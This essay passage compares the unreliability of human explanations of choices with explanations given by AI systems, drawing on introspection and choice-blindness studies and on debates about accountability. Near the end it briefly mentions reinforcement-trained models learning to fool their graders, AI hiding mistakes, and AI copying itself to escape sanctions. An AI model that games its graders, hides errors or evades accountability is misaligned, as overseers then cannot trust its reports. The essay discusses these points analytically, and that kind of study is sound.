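People's own accounts of their behaviour are less reliable than this comparison suggests. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson reviewed evidence that people often can't report what influenced them. In one of their own small experiments, they asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, without mentioning that the pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

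Another experiment resembles the tests in which researchers plant hints for language models. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean–moon", then asked them to name, for example, a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the rate of the expected answers (here, "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Almost nobody mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers, although most could still recall them. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

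When the researchers asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students said that they had probably had an effect. To see whether this was real awareness, Nisbett and Wilson calculated, for each expected answer,

awareness ratio = (students who reported an influence) / (students probably influenced)

They estimated the denominator by subtracting the number of students who would have given the answer anyway from the number who gave it. The ratio ranged from 0 to 244%, so for some answers nobody reported an influence, and for others far more students reported one than could have experienced it. Even a ratio of 100% wouldn't have shown that the students who reported an influence were the ones who had experienced it.

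Nisbett and Wilson describe a case closer to a mistake, from research by Bibb Latané and John Darley. People who overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure in the next room were less likely to help if they thought that others could hear it too. Latané and Darley asked them in every way they could think of whether the other people had influenced them, and the participants persistently said no. When the researchers described the experiments to outsiders, the outsiders also predicted that the presence of others would make no difference. Both groups were wrong, and the participants' explanations contained nothing that an outsider couldn't have supplied.

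These results don't give a general rate of human error. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better. *Telling Just What We Know (2025)* objects that the stocking experiment doesn't test introspection on a decision. It argues that introspection is properly about the process of deciding, which psychologists have confused with the causes of that process. A shopper might accurately report that she compared the fabrics and liked the last one best, without knowing why she liked it.

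This may be a sound defense of introspection, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain an error. If the shopper had chosen badly while buying for a hospital, her employer would want to know that the order of the samples had influenced her.

### Defending a choice they had not made

The stocking experiment shows that position influenced the group, but not which shoppers it influenced. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving false explanations. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it, except that in three of these pairs he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph.

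Participants noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%) at the time. The figure was at most 26% when it included people who said afterwards that they had noticed something. Participants were no better at detecting the switch when the two faces looked less alike. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards confirmed people had missed the switch and weren't just too embarrassed to speak up.

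Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a switch found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some participants cited a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde, so it can't have been a reason for their original choice. Other explanations fitted only the original face. One man, for example, praised the woman's smile, although the woman in the photograph he was holding looked solemn. At least in those cases, participants had retained some trace of their real choice.

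The experiment resembles the one in which Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's response. Claude usually disowned the word, while most people accepted the switched face. This doesn't show that Claude is better at introspection, because the unrelated word was an obviously odd answer, whereas participants had seriously considered both faces a few seconds earlier and had little at stake in the choice.

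Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they say had been cited constantly but never developed into a research programme. The people in these studies gave confident false explanations even though they had all four kinds of understanding, so such an explanation from a machine doesn't by itself show that it lacks human-like understanding.

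### A double standard

Zerilli and colleagues go further, arguing that it is a double standard to demand the internal workings of AI systems that help decide who gets a loan or parole while accepting people's stated reasons. Critics call these systems unacceptably opaque, but a loan officer may favour a well-dressed applicant without realising it. A judge can say how much weight she gave each factor in sentencing, but not how her brain arrived at those weights.

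They would accept explanations of the kind people give. In one of their examples, a driver learns from an insurer's program that he would have qualified for the cheapest rate if he had done no more than 10% of his driving at night. They think the required standard should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. But they allow a stricter standard for machines that could become much more accurate and less biased than people.

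In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill accepts for the sake of argument that AI systems are as transparent as people, but argues that their hidden processes differ. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, so their hidden processes are fairly uniform and we know roughly what to expect from them. AI systems change quickly and learn from very different data, so their hidden processes may produce decisions that no person would make.

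Hill's main examples are human extinction and new forms of discrimination, but his point applies equally to ordinary errors. When a colleague says "I was careless", her listeners fill in the rest from what they know about how tired people make mistakes. If they do the same for a language model, they may be completely wrong. For example, it would be wrong to think that Claude 3.5 Haiku had forgotten to carry the 1 when adding. A machine may therefore have to explain more than a person to convey as much. Günther and Kasirzadeh likewise argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that stricter standards for algorithms are sometimes justified. The extra detail can come from logs and experiments, so the machine does not need to care or feel anything to provide it.

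### Living up to a reason

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, gives a different answer, based on what people do after they explain themselves. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience commits herself to that standard. If she hires someone with even less experience the next day, her colleagues will call her inconsistent. To avoid this, she will tend to make experience count in later decisions, even if it wasn't the real reason for the first, so her explanation becomes more accurate over time.

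Later choice-blindness studies support him. When participants saw the same pairs of faces again, they tended to pick the face they had defended rather than the one they had first chosen. In another study, researchers misled people about which side of a political issue they had supported. Many accepted the view falsely attributed to them and gave reasons for it. The change was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

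Peters contrasts this with AI systems in which one program makes the decision and another explains it. Suppose the first program relies on ethnicity to predict reoffending, but the second attributes the prediction to age. The explanation doesn't affect the next prediction, so it will stay false until a programmer corrects it.

A language model is different because the same system acts and explains, and its explanation can influence what it does for the rest of the session. An experimenter could measure this by asking an agent to explain one decision, giving it twenty similar ones, and comparing its choices with those of a copy that gave no explanation. If explaining made the agent act more often on the reason it had given, the agent would have a limited form of what Peters describes.

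Peters is probably too optimistic about people's explanations. He infers that they are mostly reliable from how rarely anyone accuses people of inconsistency, but few people check for it. A recruiter who unknowingly favours applicants from her own university can say for years that she chooses on experience, without anyone noticing the bias, if those applicants also tend to be more experienced.

Acting in line with a stated reason afterwards does not make it the true explanation of an earlier choice. The participants who went on choosing the face they had defended were still wrong about why they had chosen the first time. Consistent behaviour from now on may satisfy an employer deciding whether to trust someone again, but an investigator who wants to know why a database disappeared needs the original cause.

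### Having something to lose

Peters's recruiter keeps her word partly because she would face consequences for breaking it. Dennett is willing to treat machines as having beliefs, but he doubts that the threat of consequences would work on them. According to Conscious Entities' *Consciousness Not Needed* (2019), he warns against trusting even conscious AI systems, because they could copy themselves and restore backups. Prison would mean nothing to them, and their morality would have no real sanctions behind it unless someone built in a capacity for pain.

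Zerilli and colleagues considered a similar objection, that nobody can fire, fine or jail an algorithm. They answer that society punishes people because their motives can lead them astray, so a machine without such motives doesn't need punishing. That answer was reasonable for the loan-scoring programs of 2018, but it works less well for models trained by reinforcement learning. These models can learn to fool whoever grades them, so they may have something like a bad incentive even if they don't fear being caught.

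But having something to lose also gives people a reason to hide their mistakes, a pressure that OpenAI's confession training tries to remove. Consequences are therefore more useful for making people keep a promise than for getting them to report truthfully what went wrong.

A promise also needs someone who will still be there to keep it. If a human engineer says "I'll always check the volume first", her employer can remind her of it two years later. If an agent produces the same sentence, it may be running on a different model by the next month, and the promise won't have come from that model. The company that supplies the agent can make the promise instead by building the check into its software and agreeing to pay if the check fails.
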